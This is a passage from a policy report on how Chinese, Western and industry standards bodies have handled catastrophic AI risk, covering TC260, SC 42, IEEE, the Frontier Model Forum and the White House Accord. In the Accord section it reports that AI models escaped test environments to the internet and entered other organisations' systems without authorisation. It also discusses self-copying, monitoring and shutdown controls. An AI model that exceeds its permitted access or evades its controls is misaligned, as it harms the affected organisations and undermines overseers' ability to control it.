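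TC260 added a governance principle about trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap". In Wang's view, the aim had shifted from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, with humanity's long-term survival among the things at stake. Wang's commentary appeared on the internet regulator's website, so the regulator was evidently comfortable with this language.

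The 2025 framework added to the list of dangers, but political content remained the Communist Party's main concern. Sheehan and Singer describe the party's focus on "information content risks" as unwavering.

Both versions are guidance. An auditor can't fail a developer on a principle about preventing loss of control, and a principle for grading risks doesn't specify which test results put a model in which grade. The Chinese system's requirements are in its standards.

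### What a Chinese provider has to test

TC260 published the most detailed requirements in February 2024, before the first framework. They are in TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. Providers use it for the security assessment they submit when registering a public chatbot with the regulator, so it has practical force even though it is not a mandatory national standard.

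TC260-003 includes a short passage on long-term risks but doesn't explain how to test for them. The passage tells providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons.

The content requirements are completely different. An annex lists 31 risks in five groups, including threats to state power, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a manual check, it draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Reviewers must also check at least 4,000 items of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.

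The model from the earlier example, which can guide a novice through making a pathogen, could pass this assessment. None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, though questions on terrorism or national security might touch on them. Even if the question bank covered these weapons, the pass mark would be too lenient, because it allows 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but not for pathogen instructions, since even one correct set is too many.

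The Chinese documents show that a standards body can write numerical requirements for a general-purpose model, as TC260 did within about 15 months of ChatGPT's release. But TC260 could choose its pass marks freely because reviewers can easily recognise a bad answer about politics or discrimination. Judging whether an answer really helps someone make a weapon takes a specialist.

### The standards that followed

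Four national standards on the security of generative AI came out of this part of the Chinese system in 2025.

| Standard | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025 | Mandatory | Labels on AI-generated content |
| GB/T 45652-2025 | Recommended | Security of data for pre-training and fine-tuning |
| GB/T 45674-2025 | Recommended | Security of data annotation, in which people label examples for training |
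| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended | Basic security requirements for generative AI services |

Two of the four standards cover data, one covers content labelling, and one covers services as a whole and builds on TC260-003. None is mainly about weapons or loss of control. The labelling standard is the only mandatory one, and labels help people recognise deepfakes but don't protect them from pathogens.

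Four documents are a small sample, and they exclude standards from other Chinese committees. They are also weak evidence of how TC260 responded to its own framework, because work on the data and service standards had started before September 2024. TC260 has since drafted a plan for future work, called the AI Safety Standards System. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites this draft alongside the framework and the safety policies of Western developers. More standards on frontier risk may therefore follow, but turning the plan into tests that a developer can fail would take much more work.

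### Does state direction change the result?

Corporate membership of standards committees can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears in China. Industry is heavily represented on Europe's JTC 21, but in China a powerful regulator guides the committee, has published warnings about human survival and can make standards mandatory. Even so, China's first numerical requirements were about content and data.

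There are some good objections to this argument. Large technology companies help to draft Chinese standards too, so corporate influence is present in China as well. The Chinese state also wants its AI industry to grow, and might avoid expensive requirements for the same reasons an American company would. And the two systems are only partly alike, since a rule against content that threatens state power is not what IEEE's volunteers meant by ethics. The committees may have neglected catastrophic risk for different reasons, the Chinese one because the party had another priority and the Western ones because their members did.

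The objections weaken the comparison but don't overturn it. If companies had been the main obstacle, one would expect a state with this much control over them to have got further on weapons, where it has no obvious reason to side with industry. It did get further in its guidance, but by the end of 2025 it had not done so in its testable standards.

The British case supports a similar conclusion, though less directly. Companies hold a majority on the British AI committee, which fits the corporate explanation. But the government built an institute to work on frontier risk instead of bringing the issue to that committee, and it sent the standards system a text on cyber security. BSI's output after 2023 therefore reflects the government's choice of venue as well as the interests of BSI's members.

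In both countries, the first formal standards covered subjects where a regulator or customer already wanted something specific and an ordinary assessor could check the result. China's 2023 rules on generative AI created a need for content tests, just as the EU's AI Act created a need for standards on high-risk systems. Neither Britain nor China had a law that required developers to test whether their models could help with weapons or would resist shutdown.

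Someone who looks only at whether a country has a functioning standards system could easily miss this difference. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an international comparison, reserves its top tier for arrangements that cover standards development, international participation, certification or testing, and regular updates. These criteria are sensible, but a country could meet all four with standards that cover only labelling and data.

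The next few years should provide a better test. TC260 could turn its warnings about weapons into a national standard with required evaluations, and the Chinese government could make that standard mandatory without a vote by other countries. If both happen while SC 42 and BSI still have nothing comparable, state direction will look much more important than it does now, and so will the role of companies in standards systems without state direction.

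## Frontier AI standards written outside the established bodies

Frontier AI companies began writing rules on catastrophic risk a few months before the Bletchley summit, starting with an industry association and policies for their own models. In 2026 they began planning organisations that would set common standards and certify auditors. National standards bodies have no vote in these projects, so a new document needs the agreement of a few companies instead of dozens of countries.

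### The Frontier Model Forum

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists voluntary commitments that a group of AI companies made to the American government in July 2023. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models for weaknesses, including national security dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only generative ones more powerful than GPT-4 and its competitors. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering much the same issues took effect.

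Four of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then announced the Frontier Model Forum, according to *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The forum identifies good practice, helps develop standards, promotes research, and helps companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses on large risks to public safety and security, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

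For membership purposes, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so companies slightly behind the leaders can join.

The member companies fund the Forum through their fees and hold every seat on its board, whereas IEEE limits producers like them to a third of a balloting group. The comparison is a little unfair because the Forum publishes technical reports and leaves formal standards to others. The Forum also says it does not lobby, though it does comment on draft guidance and has done so twice at NIST.

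### Frontier safety frameworks after Seoul

Frontier safety frameworks spread faster than an ISO standard could have. Anthropic announced its framework in September 2023, and 16 companies committed to publishing one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In those eight months, an ISO committee could have held a proposal ballot and begun a draft.

The Frontier Model Forum later counted 12 developers with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Cohere is Canadian, G42 is from Abu Dhabi and Naver is South Korean. The other nine are American or American-owned, and none of the 12 is Chinese.

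Most frameworks have the same basic elements, but the Forum found "significant variation in how they are implemented". Two developers may both have a threshold for biological weapons but test for it so differently that nobody can compare the results.

The Forum's remedy is a series of technical reports on how to carry out each element, which it hopes will help people write standards. The obvious place for the results is INCITS 594, which the Forum's director has publicly supported.

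Frameworks could spread this fast because each company needed only its own management's approval. For the same reason, a company can weaken or withdraw its framework without outside approval.

### The Appia Foundation

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had helped found the Appia Foundation. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software projects, hosts Appia. OpenAI said Appia would help develop a "missing trust layer" between standards and the people who check whether companies follow them.

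Standards usually describe in general terms what a company should do, and an assessor has to decide what evidence is good enough. Appia plans to write open specifications that turn international standards and established frameworks into practical assessment criteria. The specifications will be modular and cover the whole chain from infrastructure to models and applications. A company that builds an application on someone else's model could then reuse the evidence about that model and assess only its own part.

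OpenAI's advice on outside evaluations shows how specific such criteria could be. OpenAI recommends that evaluators disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. These details matter because a model that seems harmless when it can only answer questions may be dangerous when it can also run software.

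What Appia's specifications cover depends on the documents it starts from. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention weapons, so a faithful set of criteria for it wouldn't either. The specifications would cover catastrophic risk only if Appia counts developers' own frameworks among the "established frameworks" it uses. Appia also has no evident power to make anyone use its specifications, so customers or regulators would have to ask for them.

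OpenAI did not name the other founders in its announcement or explain how Appia would make decisions. It is unclear whether Appia had finished a specification by December 2026.

The same announcement lists eight other standards and pre-standards groups that OpenAI takes part in or helped found. They include consortia on AI agents, secure AI and the origin of digital content. SC 42 is the only listed group in which countries vote.

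### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the most ambitious of the new bodies, an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before their public release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

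Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The news site The Information reported the plan on 24 September, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and those that followed. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had discussed several well-known people as possible chief executives. It does not seem to have opened by early December.

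The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is private, but the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel members, and expulsion usually ends a broker's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

The three companies plan for the authority to operate without government oversight, and they have not said what enforcement powers it would have. No law requires a developer to join. A developer that objected to a test result could presumably leave and keep selling its models, with some damage to its reputation. The authority would therefore be private, like FINRA, but would lack the legal backing that makes FINRA effective.

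The companies had preferred federal oversight, according to The Information, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

### OpenAI's call for American-led standards

On 21 September, between these two reports, OpenAI called on the United States to lead other countries in developing global standards for frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). OpenAI was especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take on more of the work of developing their successors. It warned that people might lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understood.

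OpenAI suggested standards in three areas:

- How to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research AI does by itself inside a company.
- How people should oversee automated research, and which processes should trigger an immediate human review.
- How to classify, track and report incidents, using common levels of severity.

A leading developer wanted an international standard on rapid AI self-improvement. IEEE's superintelligence committee had proposed something similar in 2016, when it listed such self-improvement among the events that should trigger a special review.

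The work would run through the American institute CAISI and national industry bodies, and build on the network of safety institutes in other countries. OpenAI stressed that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to write them into law. OpenAI compared this to aviation, in which countries share technical standards but keep national authority.

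Aviation standards work because national regulators require approval, and an aircraft without it can't carry passengers. The proposal lacks such a requirement, which governments could add for AI, but OpenAI did not ask them to.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House later named SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

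The Accord came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests.

The companies agreed to four layers of controls but at first set no dates. The administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines with them, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

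| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | How independent the team is from the people who build the model |
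| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit has to be finished |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it doesn't meet |

The Accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among its risks, and sets out monitoring and audits as measures against them. It therefore addresses some catastrophic risks by the test used for other documents, though only in outline.

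A company that signed the Accord should be checking whether its models can guide a novice through making a pathogen, as in the earlier example. ISO/IEC 42001 does not specifically require this check. If the company finds that a model has this ability, the Accord calls for someone to remedy the problem, but it sets no capability level at which the company must withhold the model.

To meet the January deadline, each company may write its own standards rather than share one set. The White House said the companies would have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month earlier, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. The companies did agree to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, which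 could eventually give auditors a shared standard to use.

Two weeks after the signing, Londono discussed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the White House and leading AI companies had released. Like the Accord, it is voluntary and relies on self-regulation. It may be another name for the Accord or a separate document, and no official explanation seems to be public. The December deadlines apply to the Accord.

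### Fort's three models

Fort argued in 2024 that government safety institutes should take a larger part in writing international standards. The institutes employed technical experts, already worked with one another, and could bring together a country's companies and researchers. As government bodies, they also had some claim to represent the public.

Fort thought SC 42 had several weaknesses besides its slow procedure. It can't set its own agenda, because it responds to proposals from its members. Those members are general standards organisations that know little about AI and have to consult people in their own countries, which gives industry a chance to influence them. ISO and IEC also charge for most of their standards, whereas an institute, which doesn't depend on sales, could publish its work free.

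Fort compared the responsiveness and legitimacy of three ways for institutes to get involved. Responsiveness is how quickly a group can write and revise standards. Legitimacy depends on broad participation, endorsement by the relevant countries and protection from industry capture.

| | Like-minded countries | United States and China | SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | The two countries, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Its national bodies, with institutes as advisers |
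| Responsiveness | High | Medium | Low |
| Legitimacy | Low | Medium | High |
| Expertise | High | High | Low |
| Example of a suitable standard | Safety thresholds for frontier models | Plans for responding to incidents | Shared methods for interpreting models |

Fort assigned these scores by judgement rather than calculating them from data. The low score for legitimacy looks harsh, given that Fort wrote that the first group's exclusivity might "slightly decrease" legitimacy. Fort also hoped for an "AISI effect", in which other countries would copy the institutes' standards out of respect for the institutes.

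Fort thought governments could use more than one model. A small group could agree on a standard quickly and later submit it to SC 42. But most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff, which would depend on political will.

### What has happened since 2024

The closest thing to Fort's first model is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised a common framework, supported by common technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They named cyber misuse, weapons and loss of control as priorities, and saw a role for the international network of institutes in making test results comparable.

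The declaration's signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers also committed to having fail-safe ways of shutting down the models they control, even during training and internal use. This overlaps with what IEEE's volunteers meant by corrigibility, which included more than a shutdown mechanism.

However, only four of the eleven parties in Fort's first group signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The other governments that signed were Bahrain, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Sierra Leone. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both the Paris declaration and the White House Accord. A common standard would need much wider support among the countries and companies that build the most capable models.

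The institutes have moved slowly towards the role Fort wanted for them. In October 2026, Britain's AISI offered to help industry develop practices that could later become formal standards, close to the path Fort described. It also mentioned working with the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently a new name for CAISI. But the White House gave the main job under the Accord to the companies. The director of national intelligence chairs its task force, and the four layers include no specific role for CAISI.

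Fort was right that a small expert group can work faster than SC 42. The strongest evidence is the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in less than a year for the AI Office, an organisation Fort considered similar to a safety institute. The experts had a legal mandate and a deadline. The safety institutes had plenty of expertise but usually no legal mandate or deadline, and by late 2026 they had produced more tests and guidance than standards.

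Companies were even faster. In all three of Fort's models, governments or national bodies are in charge, so none covers an authority that three developers set up for themselves.

SC 42 has also done a little better than one would expect from its scores. Singapore's project on testing chatbots drew on joint tests by the institutes' network and started about seven months after the second round. The project's editor came from a safety organisation. Fort had wanted institutes to bring their expertise into SC 42 in roughly this way. The resulting specification, however, is still some way from publication.

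The second model, centred on the United States and China, seems to have made the least progress. President Xi was due at the White House in late September, but the two countries' institutes do not seem to have begun a joint standards process since then.

### Can developers regulate themselves?

Critics of the new arrangements worry most about industry capture. Developers fund and run the Frontier Model Forum, and Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money for a testing body. If the Standards Authority certifies auditors, developers will also influence who may audit them.

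Hassabis's defence was that the body would need "substantial" funding, because large-scale tests require a great deal of computing power and experts whom AI companies pay very well. This is a good argument for charging the industry, but the industry needn't also control the result. A government could collect a compulsory levy and let independent people decide how to spend it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, made a similar criticism of the Accord, arguing that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might help design a company's controls and then assess its own work. It might also agree to a narrow scope, and customers might then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. Two developers could fulfil the same commitment with audits of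 very different quality.

Desai wanted minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent review of their work. Schellman, which Desai runs, sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from such rules, but the Accord does have a gap, which private organisations have begun to fill. For example, the accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC have combined a traditional audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, to be repeated every quarter.

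The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

The people who signed or promoted the Accord disagree about how much more it needs. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as largely settled. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that safety is how companies earn trust, which suggests that customers will punish careless companies. That may work for a product that fails visibly and often, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe that happens once.

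Huang signed an agreement on controls even though he had said two weeks earlier that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". The companies evidently didn't have to share a view of the danger to agree to monitor it.

Self-regulation also has independent supporters. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued that AI companies already have internal safety systems, and that independent standard-setting and auditing would suit them better than a regulator under White House control. A president could use such a regulator to favour some companies and punish others. But this argument also supports independence from companies, and the Standards Authority as planned would be independent only from politicians.

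The last main objection is about who is left out. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Gomez has a commercial interest because Cohere competes with these companies, but Cohere has also published a safety framework and signed the Paris declaration, so it would be hard to dismiss him as an opponent of safety rules.

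OpenAI's September proposal said that international standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, and that the work should involve developers of both open and closed models, independent experts and academics. It did not list consumer groups, trade unions or civil rights organisations. At SC 42, Consumers International and the trade union confederation can at least read and comment on drafts as liaisons, even if they struggle to afford it.

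Their absence probably affects the choice of subjects. The Forum and the Accord concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and models that exceed their permissions, and offer much less to a job applicant rejected by a biased model. The companies could fairly reply that SC 42 and Europe's JTC 21 already work on bias, and that a second set of standards would waste the time of the few experts available.

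## Which explanations fit the cases

The established standards bodies left weapons and loss of control mostly to companies, governments and appointed experts. They did so to different degrees and under different rules, which makes it possible to test the usual explanations. The table compares six of these bodies and counts only projects that have catastrophic risk as a main subject, which excludes general risk management standards.

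| Body | Who votes | Who asked for the work | Main subjects | First formal project on catastrophic risk | What set it off, or where the subject went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Interested people who join a balloting group | Its own volunteers | Ethical design, transparency, bias, personal data | P3395, authorised in September 2023 | Probably research published that summer |
| SC 42 | National bodies, one vote each | National bodies and its own working groups | Data, testing, engineering methods | None confirmed; a preliminary item on AI safety was new in May 2026 | Proposer not public; an expert from SaferAI leads it |
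| JTC 21 | National bodies, with weighted votes | The European Commission | The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | None | The Commission gave it to the authors of the Code of Practice |
| INCITS/AI | Paying members | Its members | American input to SC 42 | INCITS 594, announced in June 2026 | Proposer not public; frontier developers had asked NIST for something similar |
| BSI | Members of its committees | Its committees | Robot ethics, AI in healthcare | None found | The government created AISI |
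| TC260 | Committee members, guided by the internet regulator | The Chinese government | Content, data, labelling | None by the end of 2025 | Guidance documents from 2024 onwards |

IEEE was first, four years after leaving out its superintelligence chapter. The scope of P3395, set out in IEEE's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, covers malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and "rogue AI's", and a planned strategy for reducing them. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had used the same four headings in an overview of catastrophic AI risks that June, so IEEE probably took the wording from there.

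A year later the working group seemed to be returning to familiar subjects. *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024) summarised its areas of attention as accountability, privacy, data rights, misuse and the stability of global infrastructure. Its main example was the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world in July 2024. An AI failure that spread in the same way through hospitals and power grids could be a catastrophe, but the summary doesn't mention rogue AI. IEEE lists the project as active and has not published a standard from it.

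### Revenue and demand

ISO and IEC get part of their income from selling documents, and only a few companies would need a standard for frontier AI developers. If low expected sales were the main reason standards bodies focused on near-term ethics, organisations that sell standards would avoid catastrophic risk and those that give their work away would address it.

The idea that standards bodies favour topics with many potential buyers fits SC 42's programme fairly well, since ISO/IEC 42001 suits almost any organisation. But NIST gives its guidance away, so a need for buyers doesn't explain why it left loss of control out of its generative AI profile. INCITS charges its members, yet it started a project that directly concerns only a few companies. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) points out that international bodies have also written safety standards for nuclear energy. The market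 for those standards is small too, since there are few nuclear operators.

Weak demand is a better explanation than lost revenue. In comments to NIST, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) argued that the usual incentives to adopt a standard are strongest when the standard bears closely on a sale. A hospital buying diagnostic software can ask for proof that the software works equally well for men and women, but the hospital has no reason to ask how a laboratory runs its experiments. The three organisations concluded that market demand for standards on AI safety research was probably lower than the need for them.

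The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, wants standards to be market-driven. It says one source of overlap and duplication is participants who use standards projects to pursue public policy aims. Anyone who proposed a project on catastrophic risk in 2019 could have expected that complaint, because no customer was asking for such a standard. By 2025 frontier developers were asking for guidance, and an American project followed within a year.

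### Who was in the room

The membership explanation has two versions. In one, companies kept catastrophic risk off the agenda because discussing it might lead to expensive rules. In the other, the people who cared about it weren't there to raise it.

There is good evidence that the leading AI organisations were largely absent from standards work. In 2019 Cihon found that, of these organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that mirrors SC 42, and none sat on the British one. IEEE's P7000 groups had very few volunteers from such organisations. Hallensleben, writing as JTC 21's chair in *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025), reported that little had changed by late 2024, and that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were "singularly focused on competition" and did not prioritise having their engineers spend time on standards.

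IEEE's case is hard to explain, because people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute chaired its superintelligence committee and had a chance to do more than write a chapter. *Standardizing Ethical Design for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Bryson and Winfield, 2017) reports that IEEE asked each of the eight committees behind the first draft to identify issues that a new standard could address. By May 2017 four groups were drafting standards, on ethical design, transparency, privacy and bias. Either the superintelligence committee proposed nothing that would work as a standard, or nobody took up what it proposed.

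There is little sign that companies kept catastrophic risk out of the standards, though they may have in some cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, asked for separate guidance on frontier AI, and China's testable standards left out weapons even though a powerful regulator guides the committee that writes them. Corporate influence probably did more to make the existing standards undemanding than to determine which subjects they covered.

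### Consensus

Formally, an ISO/IEC draft can pass with a quarter of the votes against it, but Hallensleben writes that in practice people take consensus to mean near-unanimity. In a committee that works this way, a determined minority could get a contentious subject dropped long before a ballot.

The EU's Code of Practice is the best evidence for this explanation. Its chairs didn't need anyone's vote, and they kept loss of control in the text. But standards bodies have often written about bias, which is contentious too. For example, under an American rule of thumb, an employer may be discriminating if it selects people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

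SC 42 avoided such disagreements by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, so countries with different ideas of fairness could accept a text that did not define fairness. The need for agreement therefore tends to make the text on a subject blander without removing the subject from the programme. It also slows the work, since newcomers sometimes reopen points on which a committee had almost agreed.

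No public record shows members voting down a proposal on catastrophic risk. The records omit most arguments, so someone may have withdrawn an unpopular idea before it reached a ballot. Still, SC 42 has repeatedly advanced proposals over the objections of major countries, so one well-prepared sponsor could probably have brought this subject to a vote.

### Immature science

Standards bodies usually start on a new field only once research and development have reached "a certain level of maturity and stability", according to Hallensleben, who thought generative AI had not reached it. This explanation fits the dates of P3395, SC 42's project on testing chatbots and INCITS 594, which all began after the release of ChatGPT. By the time of INCITS 594, a dozen developers had published frameworks that a committee could work from.

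The science is still unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) catalogues problems that remained open a decade after IEEE's first draft. Its 29 authors include people with strong reasons to want standards on the subject, such as James Gealy, who edits SC 42's chatbot project, and Richard Mallah, who co-chaired IEEE's superintelligence committee.

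However, standards bodies have not always waited for settled science. IEEE's transparency standard started from the idea that it should always be possible to find out why a system made a particular decision. Bryson and Winfield, who both worked on the standard, called this a "radical proposition", and in 2017 nobody could do it reliably for a large neural network. SC 42 has a project on explainability even though, as Fort notes, NIST still listed it in 2024 among the subjects that needed more basic research.

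Practical suggestions also existed well before 2023. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity proposed a checklist for researchers to record, before building a system, what exactly it was supposed to do, how they had made it robust and how they would check it. A standard could instead sort projects into levels of risk and specify precautions for each, which is roughly what frontier safety frameworks do now. A committee could have drafted either in 2019. Immature science therefore explains why nobody standardised a test for dangerous capabilities, but not why there was no project at all.

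### What lawmakers wanted

JTC 21 is the clearest case of a committee working on what it was asked to. The Commission had a draft of its request ready in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and the final version did not mention generative AI. When Hallensleben wrote, none of the committee's more than 40 work items dealt with the specifics of generative AI.

American policy also encouraged a focus on ordinary products. A February 2019 executive order, quoted by NIST (2019), called for technical standards that reflected federal priorities for "innovation, public trust, and public confidence" in AI. Someone trying to increase public confidence would naturally start with transparency and bias.

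The lack of a legislative mandate can't be the whole reason standards bodies didn't work on catastrophic risk, because they worked on near-term harms without one. IEEE authorised its bias project in 2017 and SC 42 added societal concerns to its programme in 2018, though no legislature had told either to do so. Privacy is different, since Europe's data protection law gave companies an obvious reason to want standards.

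Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that scandals strongly influenced what lawmakers wanted. They cite resistance to a discriminatory algorithm for sorting British visa applications, and American laws on AI in job interviews and on bots that don't identify themselves. A rejected applicant can complain to a newspaper or a court, but catastrophic risks had produced no such victims. If people wait for such victims, the law will come too late.

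The result was different where lawmakers took an interest in catastrophic risk. Once the AI Act covered models with systemic risk, the Commission had experts write rules on weapons and loss of control within a year. This is strong evidence that a mandate matters, but the Commission changed both the subject and the procedure, and their effects can't be separated.

### What participants believed

Some of the people who wrote the early standards said they thought the danger was imaginary. Alan Winfield co-chaired IEEE's committee on general principles, led IEEE's work on transparency, and helped draft BSI's guide to robot ethics. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (Winfield, 2014), published before any of that work came out, he compared fears of runaway machine intelligence to fears about the misuse of faster-than-light travel. He thought these fears distracted people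 from real dangers such as climate change and bioterrorism.

He took the same view at a British Academy debate in 2017. In his opening statement, reproduced in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), he called the threat of an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy" and turned to the "rather unintelligent AIs" that were already deciding loan applications. He wanted "good old fashioned (and rather dull) safety engineering".

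Bryson and Winfield's reason was that "mere intelligence is no more of a direct threat than mere strength". They wrote that machines already outperformed people at chess, arithmetic and lip-reading, and none had become ambitious as a result. This is a good answer to films about robot uprisings, but a weaker one to IEEE's own superintelligence committee, whose argument about shutdown applied even to a machine with a mundane goal.

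Their opinion was common among AI researchers. Two months before IEEE's first draft came out, Baum (2016) reported that many considered superintelligence irrelevant. He quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

These statements are the best evidence that the priorities were sincere, but they don't show how any committee reached a decision. Winfield had publicly invited people to suggest missing subjects, two researchers from a centre on existential risk sat on his committee, and IEEE kept the superintelligence chapter through two drafts. The statements are also weak evidence about SC 42, whose members have left no comparable ones.

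Sincere doubt about superintelligence also doesn't explain the neglect of weapons. Winfield named bioterrorism as a danger that deserved more attention, and a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen without having goals of its own or superhuman intelligence. No such model existed in 2014, but by 2023 developers were testing for this ability, and a person could take the risk seriously while still thinking that superintelligence didn't merit serious discussion.

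### Commitments made before ChatGPT

None of the six explanations fully accounts for the slow response after 2023, when money, public attention and some legal interest had arrived. The response was slow partly because the committees were busy. SC 42 had set up most of its structure and programme between 2018 and 2021, and Hallensleben describes the work as "saturating the expert community", which left little attention for newer concerns. JTC 21 was already late with the ten standards it owed the Commission.

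The early choices lasted longer than the reasons for them. In 2018 it was reasonable for a committee to plan several years of work on data quality, bias and terminology, because few members expected dangerous general-purpose models soon, no customer or legislature was asking about them, and most of those who were worried worked elsewhere. By the time this changed, the volunteers were already fully occupied. The newer projects started where outsiders, such as Singapore and SaferAI, were willing to do the work.

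### Cihon's advice to join

In 2019, Cihon, then a researcher affiliated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warned that ISO was working mainly on market efficiency and IEEE mainly on ethics, and that both might neglect a culture of safety in AI research. Cihon thought standards were worth pursuing because trade rules, government purchasing and large customers already spread them around the world. Rival laboratories might also trust one another more if each knew which precautions the other had publicly agreed to take.

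Researchers could do several things about it:

- Join the national mirror committee. In the United States this cost from several hundred to several thousand dollars a year.
- Get appointed to the SC 42 working group on trustworthiness, or volunteer for IEEE's projects on transparency and fail-safe design.
- Have an international organisation such as the Partnership on AI become a liaison, which can propose standards and nominate experts.
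- Write a specification elsewhere and submit it to ISO and IEC later, as Adobe did with the PDF format.

Cihon preferred SC 42 to IEEE because governments cite ISO standards in regulation, while a similar search found no government citing IEEE standards. Cihon also favored starting early, before AI standards became as political as those for 5G mobile networks, where countries were competing over patents and market share.

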